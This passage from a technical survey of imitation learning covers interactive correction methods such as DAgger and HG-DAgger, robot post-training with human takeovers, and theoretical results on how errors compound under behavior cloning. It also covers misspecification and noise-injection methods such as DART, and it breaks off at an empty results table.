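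DAgger can also be dangerous, because a half-trained policy has to drive during data collection, and its mistakes on a real road can cause accidents. A larger β gives the expert more control, but it also makes the states more like those in the original demonstrations, and at β = 1 the method is the same as behavior cloning. In *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) add that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot in a state it cannot continue from.

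In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), Kelly and colleagues let the learner drive until the person watching thinks it has entered an unsafe state. The person then takes the wheel, steers back to safety, and returns control. Only these recoveries go into the training data. The person has full control while giving examples, so the examples show how they really drive.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road where the policy had to weave between stationary cars placed roughly every 30 meters. Cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 expert actions, and received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two. DAgger became erratic in later rounds, which they tentatively attribute to the lag the expert felt as the learner took over more of the driving.

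Kelly and colleagues repeated the test with a real car and simulated obstacles. The cloned policy left the road six times and collided once, DAgger's policy left the road once and collided once, and HG-DAgger's policy did neither. They also compared each policy's steering angles with the human driver's, using a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance was 0.117 for cloning, 0.106 for DAgger and 0.083 for HG-DAgger. This is one of the few direct measurements of whether a policy drives like a person, and corrections improved it, but the evidence is weak. The test used five arrangements of obstacles, and Kelly and colleagues say they had too little data for firm conclusions. A car could also match the overall distribution of steering angles while turning at the wrong moments.

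Kelly and colleagues' learner was an ensemble, meaning several networks trained on the same task, and they recorded how much the networks disagreed when the person took over. From this they derived a threshold for dangerous disagreement. In simulation, runs that started below the threshold had about 0.6 collisions per kilometer, and runs that started above it had about 7.5. High disagreement was a reasonable sign that the policy was about to drive badly, so a system could use it to decide when to stop or call for help.

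HG-DAgger collects better examples but loses part of DAgger's theory. DAgger's proof relies on expert answers in all the states the learner reaches. In HG-DAgger, the person answers only after deciding that something is wrong, so a mistake that nobody notices goes uncorrected. Kelly and colleagues also warn against using the method for tasks where a person can't recognize danger and react quickly.

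Watching a robot constantly is tiring, so some researchers have the robot ask for help instead. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes two earlier systems, EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, that hand control to a person when the policy's predicted actions vary too much. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a model of task progress to decide when to hand over. It succeeded 90 percent of the time on an object-removal task, compared with 80 percent for ThriftyDAgger, but 45 percent of the time on a placing task, compared with 50 percent for ThriftyDAgger.

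### Robots trained on corrections

Robot developers now often clone a policy from demonstrations and then improve it with human takeovers. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) give a careful account of this in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*. Their robot handles a marker pen using two arms and two hands with 20 controlled joints each. They fine-tuned a pretrained model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, using 200 demonstrations per task.

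The operator watches and steps in when the robot seems about to fail. The robot first moves back to where it was up to five seconds earlier, so that the correction begins before the mistake. The operator then matches their hand to the robot's pose on a screen, takes over, and finishes the task. Without the matching, each correction would begin with the fingers moving into position, and the policy would learn that movement as part of the recovery.

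Three of the four tasks that allowed takeovers reached 100 percent success after corrections. The exception was passing the marker from one hand to the other, where success rose from 10 percent to 65 percent after 50 corrections and to 70 percent after 100. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the second 50 corrections added only one success, which could easily be luck. Zhu and colleagues also trained policies on the same number of extra demonstrations instead of corrections, and corrections did better on the four tasks where they could compare the two. The comparison somewhat favors corrections, since 100 corrections took about 3.9 worker-hours and 100 demonstrations took 2.0. Further rounds of corrections raised success on the marker task only to about 75 percent. To reach 20 successes in 20 trials, the team switched to reinforcement learning, which rewards success whether or not the movements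 resemble a person's.

Experts could not give corrections on a fifth task, turning the marker within one hand. The robot can move its joints back to where they were five seconds earlier, but this does not return the marker to its earlier position, so the expert cannot get back to the state that needs correcting.

In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) changed what the operator does after taking over. They noticed that operators usually continue the task from whatever odd position the robot has reached. Their operators instead bring the robot back to a familiar position, complete the current step, and then end the run. Returning to a familiar position is generally easier to learn than finishing from a strange one, and a policy that can return can try again. With five hours of training data, their robot put a shirt on a hanger and hung it up in 78.3 percent of trials. An earlier system reached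 75 percent with about 89 hours. The two systems used different robots and setups, so the ratio of hours is only a rough guide, but in the team's own comparison, RaC needed at most half as much data as training on ordinary demonstrations.

Other teams report similar jumps. *FlowDAgger* (2026) covers eight real-robot tasks with five to twenty corrections each, and *Recova* (2026) covers tabletop tasks that include stacking rings and drawing mahjong tiles. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) starts with a policy trained on recordings of people wearing sensors, then corrects it on the robot.

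| Work | Task | Corrections | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Passing a marker between hands | 100 | 10% success | 70% success |
| *FlowDAgger* | Packing a toolbox | 10 | 13% success | 80% success |
| *Recova* | Average over its tasks | Several rounds | 23.8% success | 77.5% success |
| *Pixel-UMI* | Folding a box and hanging a jacket | Two rounds | 6.8% of the task done | 79.8% of the task done |

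The toolbox gain is the largest among the eight tasks in *FlowDAgger*. On stacking Jenga blocks, where the policy already succeeded three times in four, five corrections raised its success rate by ten percentage points.

Developers also use the number of takeovers to decide when to stop collecting corrections. In *Recova*'s mahjong task, people had to step in during seven of eight runs in the first round and none of seven in the fourth. *DeMaVLA* (2026), on folding clothes, recommends the takeover rate as a practical signal of whether to collect more corrections. The rate reflects the operator's patience as well as the robot's skill, so it works best alongside a count of successes.

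Corrections sometimes stop helping well before the task is solved. In *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), a policy trained only on successful demonstrations never managed to fold a garment. Corrections improved folding quickly, but the gains then leveled off. On another task, plugging in an Ethernet cable, corrections kept helping. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) offer one reason for such limits in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. They cloned policies from 200 simulated demonstrations of a robot screwing a leg onto a table, then added three rounds of 40 corrections. The corrections dealt with missed insertions and botched screwing. But when the demonstrator had acted partly from memory, for example by pausing for a set time, the policy still got stuck lining up the leg again and again without inserting it.

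The policy saw only the last two frames, so it could not tell how long it had already been pausing. The corrections came from the same demonstrator, who still relied on memory of how long the pause had lasted. No policy with two frames of input could match the expert's corrections, so the theorem's ε_N stayed high regardless of the number of rounds. People often act from memory, so this problem is likely for any policy that sees only a short stretch of the past.

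### What recorded video lacks

To use DAgger, an engineer has to run the policy in the task and find a person who can say or show what they would do in the states it reaches. An archive of video provides neither a way to run the policy nor a person to ask. An inverse dynamics model can recover the key presses behind a gamer's clips, but not the keys the gamer would have pressed in positions they never reached.

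More video helps only if it contains the states that the policy reaches after its mistakes. Recordings of robots under human control also contain few of them. Hu and colleagues examined one percent of DROID, a widely used collection of such recordings, and found a recovery to an earlier, familiar state in only 3.68 percent of the episodes. They doubt that asking people to stage failures and recover from them on camera would work well, because staged mistakes may look quite different from the policy's own.

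Teams that train robots on video still have people correct the robots. For *EgoSteer*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 9,606 hours of first-person video, then on 187 hours in which operators controlled the robot directly, and finally on live corrections. In *Pixel-UMI*, a policy trained only on recordings of people got through 6.8 percent of the two tasks, though part of the shortfall must come from the difference between a human body and a robot's. After two rounds of corrections, a policy trained on the robot's data alone reached 73.4 percent, and including the human recordings raised this to 79.8 percent. The recordings were valuable mainly at the start, because without the first policy it would have been hard to collect successful runs on the robot.

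Some researchers try to replace the human expert, and *Learning from Failure* (2026) uses models pretrained on human video to construct the corrections. A human expert can label only states that the policy has already reached while someone was watching. The volunteers in the lifelogging proposal could in principle look at a scene their model had got into and say what they would have done. But they would have nothing at stake and the scene would not respond to their choices, conditions that Kelly and colleagues blame for unreliable labels. For a flood or a riot, their answers could differ greatly from what they would really do.

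## When errors stay small and when they grow exponentially

Asking an expert about every state the learner reaches takes a lot of the expert's time, and the usual reason for doing so is the quadratic bound on plain cloning. But Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning with the loss most engineers already use can avoid quadratic growth. On the other hand, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run when actions are continuous, as steering angles are. The results are compatible because they make different assumptions about what a learner can copy exactly.

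### Scoring whole runs

Training in the driving example minimizes the logarithmic loss, −log π(a | o). This loss is 0.69 for a recorded action to which the policy gave probability 0.5, and 4.6 for one to which it gave 0.01. The analysis behind the quadratic bound instead uses a loss of 1 for each wrong action.

Foster and colleagues start from the probability of an entire recorded run under a policy π:

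P(run) = P(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · … · π(a_T | s_T)

The factors that describe the world, such as P(s₂ | s₁, a₁), are the same for every policy. So minimizing the logarithmic loss picks the policy under which the recorded runs, taken whole, were most probable, and the learner need not know how the world works. Standard statistical theory for such estimates then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

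D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

- Π is the policy class, meaning every policy that training could produce, and |Π| is the number of policies in it.
- n is the number of recorded runs.
- δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, for instance because the recordings were unusually unrepresentative.
- D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the runs the cloned policy produces and the runs the expert produces. It adds up (√P − √Q)² over all possible runs, where P and Q are a run's probabilities under the two policies. It is 0 if the policies behave identically and 2 if they have no run in common.

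The horizon T does not appear in the guarantee, but the guarantee requires that Π contain the expert's policy, an assumption called realizability. It also requires that log |Π| stay the same as runs get longer, which it does when the same policy is used at every step, as with nearly all neural networks. If an engineer trained a separate policy for each step, log |Π| would grow with T and the guarantee would weaken in proportion.

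When the expert always does the same thing in the same state, a small D² means a small extra cost. Let R be the largest total cost a run can have. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + 4R·D²

Together, the two inequalities limit the extra cost to 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n. If every step can cost up to 1, R equals T and this limit grows linearly with T. If the run gets a single score between 0 and 1, such as whether the car arrived, the limit does not grow with T.

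Suppose a company records 10,000 drives and picks from e¹⁰⁰ policies, about as many as 144 bits can label. With δ at 5 percent, the extra cost is at most 8.3 percent of R, whether the drives last one minute or ten. For a real network with millions of weights, counting the possible settings this way gives a bound too large to be useful. Foster and colleagues also give versions of the bound for infinite policy classes. For a policy that is linear in d features, D² is roughly d/n.

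The proof uses q, the chance that the policy and the expert would choose different actions at some point in a run. The quadratic argument never uses q directly.

1. A run without any disagreement is equally probable whoever is acting. So q is the same number whether the expert's runs or the policy's own runs supply the states.
2. A run without any disagreement costs the same under both, and a run with one costs at most R more. The extra cost is therefore at most R·q.
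3. For an expert who never varies, q is at most 4D².

Step 1 carries a measurement from the demonstrations over to the policy's own runs without any loss. The older argument first bounds the per-step error ε by about log |Π|/n and then multiplies by RT. Each part of that argument can be exact, but not for the same policy. The per-step error reaches that bound only if the policy's mistakes fill whole runs, and the factor of T is needed only if a run contains a single mistake.

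In the three-state example where the quadratic bound is exact, the expert makes the critical choice once per run, so n demonstrations contain n examples of it. A learner whose class includes the right policy will get that choice wrong with a chance of about 1/n, so ε is about 1/(nT). The bound T²ε still holds, but it now comes to about T/n.

### Experts who vary

People do not always do the same thing in the same state. For a random expert, Foster and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most a constant times

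√(σ² log(|Π|/δ) / n)

plus a smaller term like the one above. The quantity σ² measures how much the expert's own random choices change the outcome. At each step, take the difference between the cost to be expected after the chosen action and the cost to be expected before the choice. Square it, average it, and add up over the run. A driver who picks at random between two equally good lanes has a σ² of zero, however unpredictable the picks are. A driver who sometimes gambles on a late overtake has a large one.

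In the worst case σ² is as large as R², and halving the extra cost takes four times as many demonstrations, compared with twice as many for a consistent expert. If every step can cost up to 1, the number of demonstrations needed again grows with T². Foster and colleagues show that no method can do better in general, even by questioning the expert. The growth returns to linear if no single action can raise or lower the expected outcome by more than a fixed amount, which is a slightly stricter form of recoverability.

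### Why asking the expert gives no general advantage

Cloning with the logarithmic loss and one policy for all steps has a guarantee of linear error growth, which matches DAgger's. Earlier guarantees for cloning were quadratic, so DAgger seemed to have a decisive advantage. Foster and colleagues also prove that no method improves on linear growth for every policy class, even if it can ask the expert about any state it reaches and each mistake reduces the total reward by at most 1.

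A driving example shows why. Suppose one trip in n takes place in snow, the snow lasts for the whole trip, and the expert driver has one of two possible habits in snow. Each wrong action adds 1 to the loss and does no lasting harm. With n recorded trips, there is a 37 percent chance that none had snow. The learner then has to guess the habit, and if it guesses wrong, which happens half the time, its loss is T on every snowy trip. The expected loss per trip is therefore about 0.18·T/n. Sending the car out n times with the expert on call doesn't help, because the learner's mistakes don't cause snow, so it is just as rare on those trips.

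Asking the expert can still help in particular cases, and Foster and colleagues construct several. In one, each step has its own policy, and DAgger's bound replaces R with the recoverability limit, which can be much smaller. In another, the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but the correction at the next step is simple. Cloning has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn to correct it. In a third, the expert's answer in a state they never visit would reveal which policy they follow. A learner that deliberately goes to that state can identify the policy immediately, but DAgger doesn't do this. Foster and colleagues call these examples somewhat contrived, and they expect that asking helps in practice for reasons the theory doesn't yet describe.

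### Tests with runs of 50 to 500 steps

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on two tasks whose length they could change without making them harder. In Walker2d, a simulated stick figure has to walk to the right by controlling its joints, and BeamRider is an Atari shooting game. In both, the expert was a trained network that always took its preferred action. The imitator started from new random weights but had the same architecture, so that its policy class contained a policy equivalent to the expert. The researchers scaled the expert's average reward to 1 at every length.

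As the horizon increased from 50 to 500 steps, the gap between imitator and expert stayed about the same in Walker2d and shrank slightly in BeamRider. The longer runs may have helped because they contain more state-action pairs.

On two other tasks, the gap between the imitator and the expert did grow with length. It grew clearly when a small language model had to close a string of brackets in the right order, and a little when a toy car had to dodge obstacles on a grid. Foster and colleagues attribute both increases to the expert's policy becoming more complicated as the task gets longer, which the theorem allows for through |Π|. They measured complexity roughly, by the size of the expert network's weights, which rose a lot in the bracket task and less in the car task. Driving across a city is probably more like the bracket task than the walking one, since a longer trip involves more kinds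 of street.

The Walker2d experiment also shows that engineers can be misled if they judge a policy by its error on held-out recordings. Several versions of the imitator trained on squared error (the squared distance between its action and the expert's) had about the same held-out error but quite different rewards. The Hellinger distance, measured on whole runs, still predicted the reward well.

All of these experts were networks rather than people. A network that always takes its highest-scoring action is the easiest case for the theory, and an imitator with the same architecture meets the realizability assumption by design.

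### Stable worlds and continuous actions

Simchowitz and colleagues study systems in which the state x and the action u are lists of real numbers, such as positions and motor forces. They chose conditions under which errors ought to be harmless. The main one is exponential stability, which means that the effect of any disturbance fades quickly. Take two runs that begin in states x₁ and x′₁ and receive actions u and u′. The system is stable if, for some c of at least 1 and some ρ between 0 and 1,

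‖x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}‖ ≤ cρᵗ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + Σ cρ^{t−k}‖u_k − u′_k‖

where the sum covers every step k up to t. With c = 1 and ρ = 0.9, a nudge of one centimeter leaves a difference of at most 0.35 centimeters ten steps later. Simchowitz and colleagues require this of the system when nobody reacts to the state, and also of the system with the expert in control. The expert is consistent and smooth, so similar states get similar actions.

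Their main theorem concerns what they call simple policies. A simple policy is smooth, looks only at the current state, and adds the same random noise everywhere, if it adds any. They construct a family of stable problems in which a learner can get its error on the demonstrations down to about ε_n = n^(−s/k), where k is the number of dimensions the expert's rule depends on and s is the rule's smoothness. Yet for any learner that returns a simple policy, some problem in the family makes the error in a run at least

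constant × 1.05ᵀ × ε_n

until it reaches a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. At 20 actions a second, 1.05ᵀ is about 130 after five seconds and 17,000 after ten. If ε_n falls with the square root of n, doubling the number of demonstrations buys about seven more steps, or a third of a second.

The theorem covers every method that learns only from the recordings, including offline reinforcement learning, which is also given the cost of each step. The large errors occur with a fixed probability, so they are not limited to a few rare runs.

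### Two systems that look the same

The proof rests on two systems that the learner cannot tell apart. In each, the state has two coordinates, a drift x and a second coordinate y, and the action has two components, u and v. With the construction's one parameter set to 1/4, the first system moves as follows:

x ← 1.25x + 0.375y + u
y ← −0.375x + 0.5y + v

Its expert plays u = −1.25x − 0.375y and v = 0.375x, which sends the drift straight to zero. The other system follows x ← −0.9375x + 0.375y + u and y ← 0.5y + v. Without correction, its drift x changes sign at each step. Its expert plays u = 0.9375x − 0.375y and leaves v at zero. When demonstrations begin with no drift, x stays at zero under both experts and y halves at every step, so the recordings from the two systems are identical.

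Both systems are stable without control. In the first, although the coefficient 1.25 alone would make drift grow, the y coordinate counteracts it and both die away. But a learner that copies the expert on the demonstrated states must play −0.375y, which cancels the effect of y. The learner then has to correct the drift itself. If it adds a correction a·x, the drift is multiplied at each step by 1.25 + a in the first system and by −0.9375 + a in the second.

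| System | Drift multiplies by | Expert's correction a | Values of a that shrink the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.25 + a | −1.25 | between −2.25 and −0.25 |
| Other | −0.9375 + a | +0.9375 | between −0.0625 and 1.9375 |

No value of a works for both systems. With the best compromise, about −0.156, the drift grows by 9.4 percent a step in either system, or by a factor of 88 over 50 steps. Both systems are stable, so the learner could avoid this growth by doing nothing, but then it would not be copying the expert in the recorded states.

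The drift comes from an ordinary learning error. Half of the runs begin in a separate region where the expert's action follows a complicated curve, and the right action there moves the state exactly to zero. The learner estimates the curve only to within ε_n, so its action leaves a tiny drift that appears in no demonstration. The drift then grows on its own.

The learner doesn't know how the world responds, so it can't rule out every policy that makes the real system unstable. Even so, a policy can avoid exponential error growth by giving up one of the conditions for being simple. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a single drifting number whose direction of drift is unknown. A policy that alternates between the two possible corrections reaches the right one within two steps and sets the drift to zero. A policy that picks one at random at each step sets the drift to zero half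 the time and otherwise enlarges it, so after ten steps only about one run in 1,000 still has any drift. A policy with memory can try one correction, see which way the system went, and use the right one from then on.

### Unstable systems and widely spread data

If the system may be unstable when left alone, like a robot on one leg that falls if it stops correcting its balance, none of these ways to avoid exponential growth works in general. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error can then double at every step until it reaches its maximum, whatever policy the learner returns, including randomized policies and policies with memory. At that rate, an error of a millimeter passes a meter in ten steps. The theorem applies only when the state has enough dimensions, about 63 for a run of 1,200 steps, which is not many for a humanoid robot. The error can grow this fast even though the expert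 in these problems keeps the system under control.

Even when a system is unstable if left alone, a wide enough range of states in the demonstrations can keep errors small. Simchowitz and colleagues call the data well spread if, at every step after the first, the expert's states have a smooth probability density over some region and rarely fall near its edge. If the expert also stabilizes the system, and the expert's policy and the learned one are both smooth, then plain cloning's error over a run of T steps is at most a constant times T times its error on the demonstrations, plus a term for the rare states near the edge.

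In the two-system construction, well-spread data would include runs that drift slightly in each direction. The two experts would respond to this drift in opposite ways, so a learner could tell which system it was in. Careful driving down the center of the lane is the least useful kind of demonstration for telling the systems apart. Some spread arises naturally when the expert's hand is unsteady, and engineers can add more by disturbing the system during recording.

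### The simulation

Simchowitz and colleagues turned their construction into a benchmark with a four-dimensional state, setting the parameter to 1/8 so that drift grew more slowly. If a policy copied the expert on y and did not correct for drift, the drift would grow by 12.5 percent a step, or about 43-fold over the longest run of 32 steps. They trained each policy on 8,192 demonstrations and tested it from 16 starting points with five training seeds.

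Plain cloning trained a small network with squared error. The network's error on held-out demonstrations fell throughout training, but its error when controlling the system rose. Choosing the version with the lowest held-out error would therefore have meant choosing the one that performed worst when controlling the system.

They compared this with a diffusion policy, which begins with random numbers and refines them into an action over several passes. Developers usually choose diffusion policies because they can represent several ways of doing a task. The expert here has only one way, but the diffusion policy still did better than plain cloning. It improved further when it predicted chunks of four or eight actions and carried out each chunk before observing the state again. Simchowitz and colleagues attribute this to the system's own stability, which has time to damp the drift because the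 policy does not react to it during a chunk.

Random actions outperformed all the learned policies. They caused larger errors at first, but the errors did not build up because the system kept returning to rest. The learned policies did worse because of how they reacted to the state, and a policy that ignored the state entirely would have been safer. The benchmark is designed to be hard, and 32 steps take under two seconds at 20 actions a second, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to a real robot. But the result shows that a policy's error can fall on recordings while rising in use, even in a system that looks harmless.

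### What a learner can copy exactly

Foster and colleagues' bound depends on q, the chance that the policy disagrees with the expert at least once in a run. If the only choice is whether to press a key, the policy can match the expert exactly, and with enough data it will do so in nearly every run. Simchowitz and colleagues consider a case with continuous actions, where a learner sees n exact samples of an unknown curve. The learner can get within about 1/n of the curve everywhere, but the chance that its guess exactly equals the true value is zero. So q is 100 percent however much data the learner has, and the bound allows the worst possible run.

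The two results deal with different errors. A policy that presses keys makes rare but possibly serious mistakes, and the theory measures error by how often they happen. When a policy steers, it makes a tiny mistake at every step, and the outcome depends on whether the policy and the world together shrink those mistakes or enlarge them. Rounding the steering angle to a grid lets the policy match the person's action exactly again, but the rounding introduces an error that can also grow exponentially.

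Foster and colleagues' theory applies to key presses in a game or on a desktop if its other assumptions hold. A person's exact timing is close to random, but the theorem has a version that covers random experts, and the randomness adds little error if a one-frame delay doesn't change the outcome.

Simchowitz and colleagues' theory applies to robot motion and to steering and pedals. An arm moving slowly through empty space under a good low-level controller is probably stable, so small errors matter little. They matter more when the robot is balancing, pouring, or pushing a part that can slip.

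Mouse movement is harder to classify. The computer records it in whole pixels, so in principle a policy could match it exactly, but people vary their mouse movements and a one-pixel error seldom matters. On a desktop, the cursor stays where the mouse leaves it, so errors in its position add up rather than multiply. They become serious when the policy clicks, because a cursor three pixels off can open the wrong menu, and the mistake then behaves like a wrong key press. In a shooting game, each mouse movement turns the player's view and so changes the next image the policy sees, which makes moving the mouse more like steering.

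Walker2d does not fit this division neatly, because its actions are continuous but its imitators did not get worse over 500 steps. The lower bounds describe the worst problem in a family, and Walker2d may not be such a problem. Foster and colleagues' proof does not explain the result either, since the imitator cannot have matched the expert's joint forces exactly. Neither their experiment nor the benchmark of Simchowitz and colleagues shows how often real tasks resemble the worst case.

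### When the policy class does not contain the expert

Realizability often fails for reasons that more data won't fix, a problem theorists call misspecification. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples. A self-driving car may be unable to recognize a hand gesture that a human driver understands. A humanoid robot has different joints from a person's, and even two robots of the same model differ through wear and manufacturing. A robot without a sense of touch may bring a peg close to a hole and then fail to insert it as a person would. The robot that saw only its last two frames, and so could not tell how long it had been pausing, had the same problem.

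A made-up case shows how the logarithmic loss can go wrong here. Suppose training can produce only two policies for a one-minute drive of 1,200 steps. Policy A copies the driver perfectly except when it snows, which happens on one drive in 10,000. On that drive, it gives each recorded action a probability of only 1 percent. Policy B always gives each recorded action a probability of 99.96 percent.

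A's average loss per drive is 0.0001 × 1,200 × 4.6, or about 0.55, and B's is about 0.5, so training selects B. But B departs from the driver at some point in about 38 percent of drives, compared with 0.01 percent for A. The snowy drive adds so much to A's average because its loss accumulates at every step, and a longer drive would add even more.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of how bad this can get. If the best policy in the class is at a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the expert, the policy chosen by the logarithmic loss can be at a distance of about ε²T, up to a maximum. When ε² is 0.0001, that is about 0.12 for a one-minute run of 1,200 steps, and for a ten-minute run the bound guarantees nothing. Without further conditions the result can be even worse, because a policy that gives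 zero probability to something the expert does once has infinite loss, and training will not select it even if it is otherwise nearly perfect. These results also apply to language models, which learn to predict the next word in the same way.

Rohatgi and colleagues analyze an estimator with a better guarantee, though it takes too much computation for realistic policies. It compares policies in pairs by the probability each gives to whole runs, and caps how much any single run can count. For any T, the policy it picks is at most a constant factor further from the expert than the best policy in the class. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that every method that adds up a separate loss for each step, as nearly all practical training does, must in some cases do worse than the best policy in the class by a factor of about T, even with unlimited data. In the example that proves it, the mismatch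 between the class and the expert is exponentially small, so it is unclear how much the result matters in practice.

The conclusion depends on how one measures the mismatch. Foster and colleagues show that the growth with T disappears if some policy in the class is close to the expert in χ² divergence, a stricter measure. This divergence is very large when a policy gives low probability to something the expert does. By this measure, policy A in the example is extremely far from the driver, although it errs on only one drive in 10,000.

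When a learner can't avoid every mistake, it matters which ones it makes, but recordings of the expert contain little information about what follows a mistake. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that the learner therefore has to act in the environment to find out which mistakes compound. Their method lets it practice from chosen starting states and rewards it for behaving like the expert. Earlier methods of this type started from the expert's own states. But a robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point gains little from practicing there if it can't reach that point. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that it helps to also start from states that a good policy within the robot's abilities would visit. In their experiments on simulated control and walking, they got such states from additional data on imperfect runs.

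*Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies imitation in an environment that may have changed since the expert was recorded. It measures misspecification as the chance that the best policy in the class departs from the expert at least once in a run, in the old environment or the new one, whichever chance is higher. Its guarantee weakens gradually as that chance rises. When runs are long and the expert is human, the chance may be close to 1, because one key press on a different frame counts as a departure.

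### Three regimes of covariate shift

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) sorts imitation problems into three regimes by how much harm covariate shift does. Behavior cloning easily solves problems in the easiest regime, while a learner can't solve those in the hardest without more help. In the middle regime, which the paper calls Goldilocks, cloning fails but a better use of the same demonstrations can succeed.

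The paper's methods for the middle regime need two conditions. First, it must be possible to recover from any single wrong action, which the paper describes as often a very strong requirement. Second, the density ratio must be bounded, so the learner may visit a state more often than the expert does, but only up to some fixed multiple. If the cloned car is at the kerb in 10 percent of its frames and the hired driver in 1 percent, the ratio is 10. Training can then count each of the driver's kerb frames ten times to match the mix of states the car will meet. If the driver was never at the kerb, the ratio is infinite and there are no kerb frames to reweight.

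In these terms, the tasks where Foster and colleagues saw no growth are at the easy end. The two-system construction is at the hard end because its experts never show any drift and the learner always has some. Well-spread demonstrations move the construction towards the middle. An engineer has to run the policy to find out which regime a task is in.

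## Reducing errors without asking an expert again

DAgger needs an expert throughout training. Many teams have the expert only for the recording sessions, so they try to include recoveries from mistakes in those recordings, or they design the policy to react less to its own errors. Some let the robot practice afterwards, usually rewarding it for succeeding at the task, whether or not a person would have acted that way.

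### Disturbing the expert's actions

Suppose a motor on the steering column adds small random turns while the hired driver steers. The car wanders, and the driver has to bring it back. The recording then contains frames taken near the kerb along with the driver's real corrections, and a half-trained policy never has to drive the car.

Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, turned this idea into a method. Too little noise shows the policy nothing new, and too much fills the recordings with states it will never reach. They therefore match the noise to the policy's own errors:

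1. Record demonstrations with an initial guess at the noise.
2. Train a policy to predict the actions the expert intended, without the noise.
3. In the recorded states, measure how far the policy's actions are from the expert's. If an action has several parts, such as steering and braking, note which parts tend to be wrong together.
4. Record more demonstrations, using random noise with the same pattern. Scale it so that its total squared size over a run equals α, an estimate of the error the finished policy will make.
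5. Retrain on all the data so far, and repeat.

If the first policy's steering is typically off by two degrees and the engineer expects the finished policy's steering to be off by one, the next round of noise has a standard deviation of one degree.

The method relies on a bound. If each error counts between 0 and 1, the policy's total error on the noisy recordings differs from its total error in its own run by at most T√(KL/2). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the policy's runs differ in probability from the noisy expert's. Step 4 reduces an estimate of KL by making the policy's actions more likely under the noisy expert. The bound is more useful for choosing the noise than as a guarantee, since for a run of 1,200 steps it falls below 12 errors only when KL is below 0.0002. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021), a later method, interprets the chosen noise as the likelihood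 of the learned policy, so the noisy expert stands in for the policy.

In simulated walking tasks, DART did about as well as DAgger, and on the humanoid it needed as little as a third of the computation. The noise lowered the simulated expert's reward by only 5 percent, whereas the policies that DAgger ran during training earned 80 percent less than the expert. On a physical robot, that difference could mean many falls. Laskey and colleagues had four people teach a real robot to push clutter aside and grasp an object. The resulting policies performed 62 percent better on average than policies cloned without the noise.

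Their analysis assumes that the noise doesn't change how the expert acts, which they acknowledge may not hold for people. A driver whose wheel twitches may slow down or grip it harder, so the recordings would show how people drive a faulty car. They also note that noise doesn't help if the policy can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyze a simpler method, which adds noise of a fixed size, equally in every direction, to some of the demonstrations. They prove that this prevents errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable with the expert in control, even if it is unstable on its own.

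This is because the policy's errors and the noise affect the car through the same controls, so the noise will push the car wherever the policy's small errors could. The demonstrations don't need to cover directions that no action can influence.

In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, plain noise matched the more elaborate methods on a running robot once the noise was large enough. On a humanoid, it was more reliable than DAgger or DART. Zhang and colleagues attribute DAgger's weaker results to the poor runs of its early policies, and DART's to shaping the noise too aggressively.

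Noise injection is still a form of imitation, and each label is an action that a person chose in a state they were really in, with something at stake. That is better evidence of human behavior than an answer given later from a video. But the data covers only states near the expert's path. It can show how a driver straightens a car that is pointing slightly off course, but not what the driver would do at a roundabout built after the recording. The noise also has to be added to the controls during recording, so the method can't improve existing recordings.

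### Computing the corrections

Pomerleau's software could compute recoveries from road geometry. In other tasks, a learned model of how the world responds can replace the geometry. *Learning from Failure* describes an earlier method of this kind, CCIL. CCIL learns the model from the demonstrations, assumes that the world behaves smoothly close to them, and generates corrective actions for nearby states.

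Generating corrections with a fitted model takes no further work from the expert, but the corrections are only as good as the model is outside the recorded states. Simchowitz and colleagues built two systems that look alike in clean recordings, so a model fitted to those recordings cannot show in which direction to correct. Pomerleau's software had an advantage because it used a fact about roads that was not in the data. Smoothness is also a doubtful assumption for a gripper, which may hold a cup in one position and drop it a millimeter to the side.

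A policy trained this way is still trained to return to states that people visited, but the actions that take it back come from the model, and a person might have recovered differently.

### More demonstrations, and more varied ones

In the 2011 kart experiment, more laps of a person's driving did not stop the clone from falling off the track. Cowling's *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports a very different result for one policy on a real robot arm. The arm had 30 seconds to pick up a green felt ball and put it in a basket, ignoring two red balls. One operator recorded the demonstrations by moving a second arm that the robot copied, and a random generator set the balls' positions each time.

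Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations, with each smaller set contained in the larger ones. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task from scratch, while SmolVLA and π0.5 had already learned from recordings of other robots. Cowling tested every model on the same ten arrangements of balls. Most of the success rates below come from 40 runs each, but those for Diffusion Policy come from 20 to 50.

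| Policy | 12 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
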